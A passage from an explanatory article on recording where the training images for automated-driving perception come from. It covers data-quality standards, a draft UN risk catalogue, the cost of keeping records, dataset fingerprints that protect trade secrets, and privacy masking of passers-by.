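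ISO/IEC 5259 is a series of standards on data quality for machine learning. ETRI, a Korean research institute, listed the series' first part, on concepts and terms, as complete in August 2024. The series is not specific to vehicles, so a carmaker would still have to decide what counts as a good label for a half-lowered curb.

The UN forum's working group on AI is preparing a document that could give authorities a common reference, which they now lack. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects vehicle rules, the group's April 2026 catalogue lists 23 risks, including data poisoning, and matches them to ISO/PAS 8800 and other standards. The UK proposed adding poor management of AI suppliers to the list. In September the document was still a draft, and the group planned to submit the formal version for the forum's June 2027 session.

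A carmaker can already require signed deliveries, named annotators and label-set versions in its supplier contracts, and refuse batches that arrive without them.

### Cost, trade secrets and people in the pictures

Developers object that keeping records takes time and brings no immediate reward. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) cites research that found a lack of organisational incentives for documenting datasets and models, and documentation that was inconsistent and incomplete.

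Recording where images came from takes little storage or computing time. A record of 1,000 bytes for each of a million images takes up one gigabyte, compared with about 2,800 gigabytes for the uncompressed pictures. Hashing all the pictures takes about an hour and a half at an assumed 500 megabytes per second. Annotators would need more time, but if they spent an extra minute on each record, a million records would take about eight working years, or roughly 1 percent of the 750 needed for fine labelling. The car and the labelling software can fill in most entries automatically. Reconstructing the history of old images is much harder, and for some of them nobody may know it any more.

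Carmakers may also want to hide which suppliers they use, where they record and how much data they have. They can publish the fingerprint of a dataset without revealing its contents. If an auditor asks about one picture, the carmaker can show that picture, its record and the 20 or so codes that link it to the published fingerprint. This proves the picture was in the dataset, but to check whether the dataset's labels are correct, the auditor still has to see a representative sample.

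Privacy is a more serious objection, because a record of place and time can reveal where a passer-by was and when. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* notes that datasheets cover whether the people in a dataset knew about its collection, but people who walk past a test car have usually not agreed to be recorded. The agencies recommend masking, which replaces personal details with realistic substitutes. A curb detector does not need real faces or number plates. But masking changes the file and therefore its hash, so the developer has to sign the masked copy as a new version. If the developer then deletes the original, nobody can check that the masking software changed only the personal details.

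Deleting a picture also conflicts with keeping a database from which no entry is ever removed. One solution is to delete the picture but keep its hash, so that the fingerprint of the remaining dataset can still be verified. The developer needs exact locations to keep test streets out of training, but it can store the coordinates separately and restrict access to them, since an annotator does not need an address to outline a curb.
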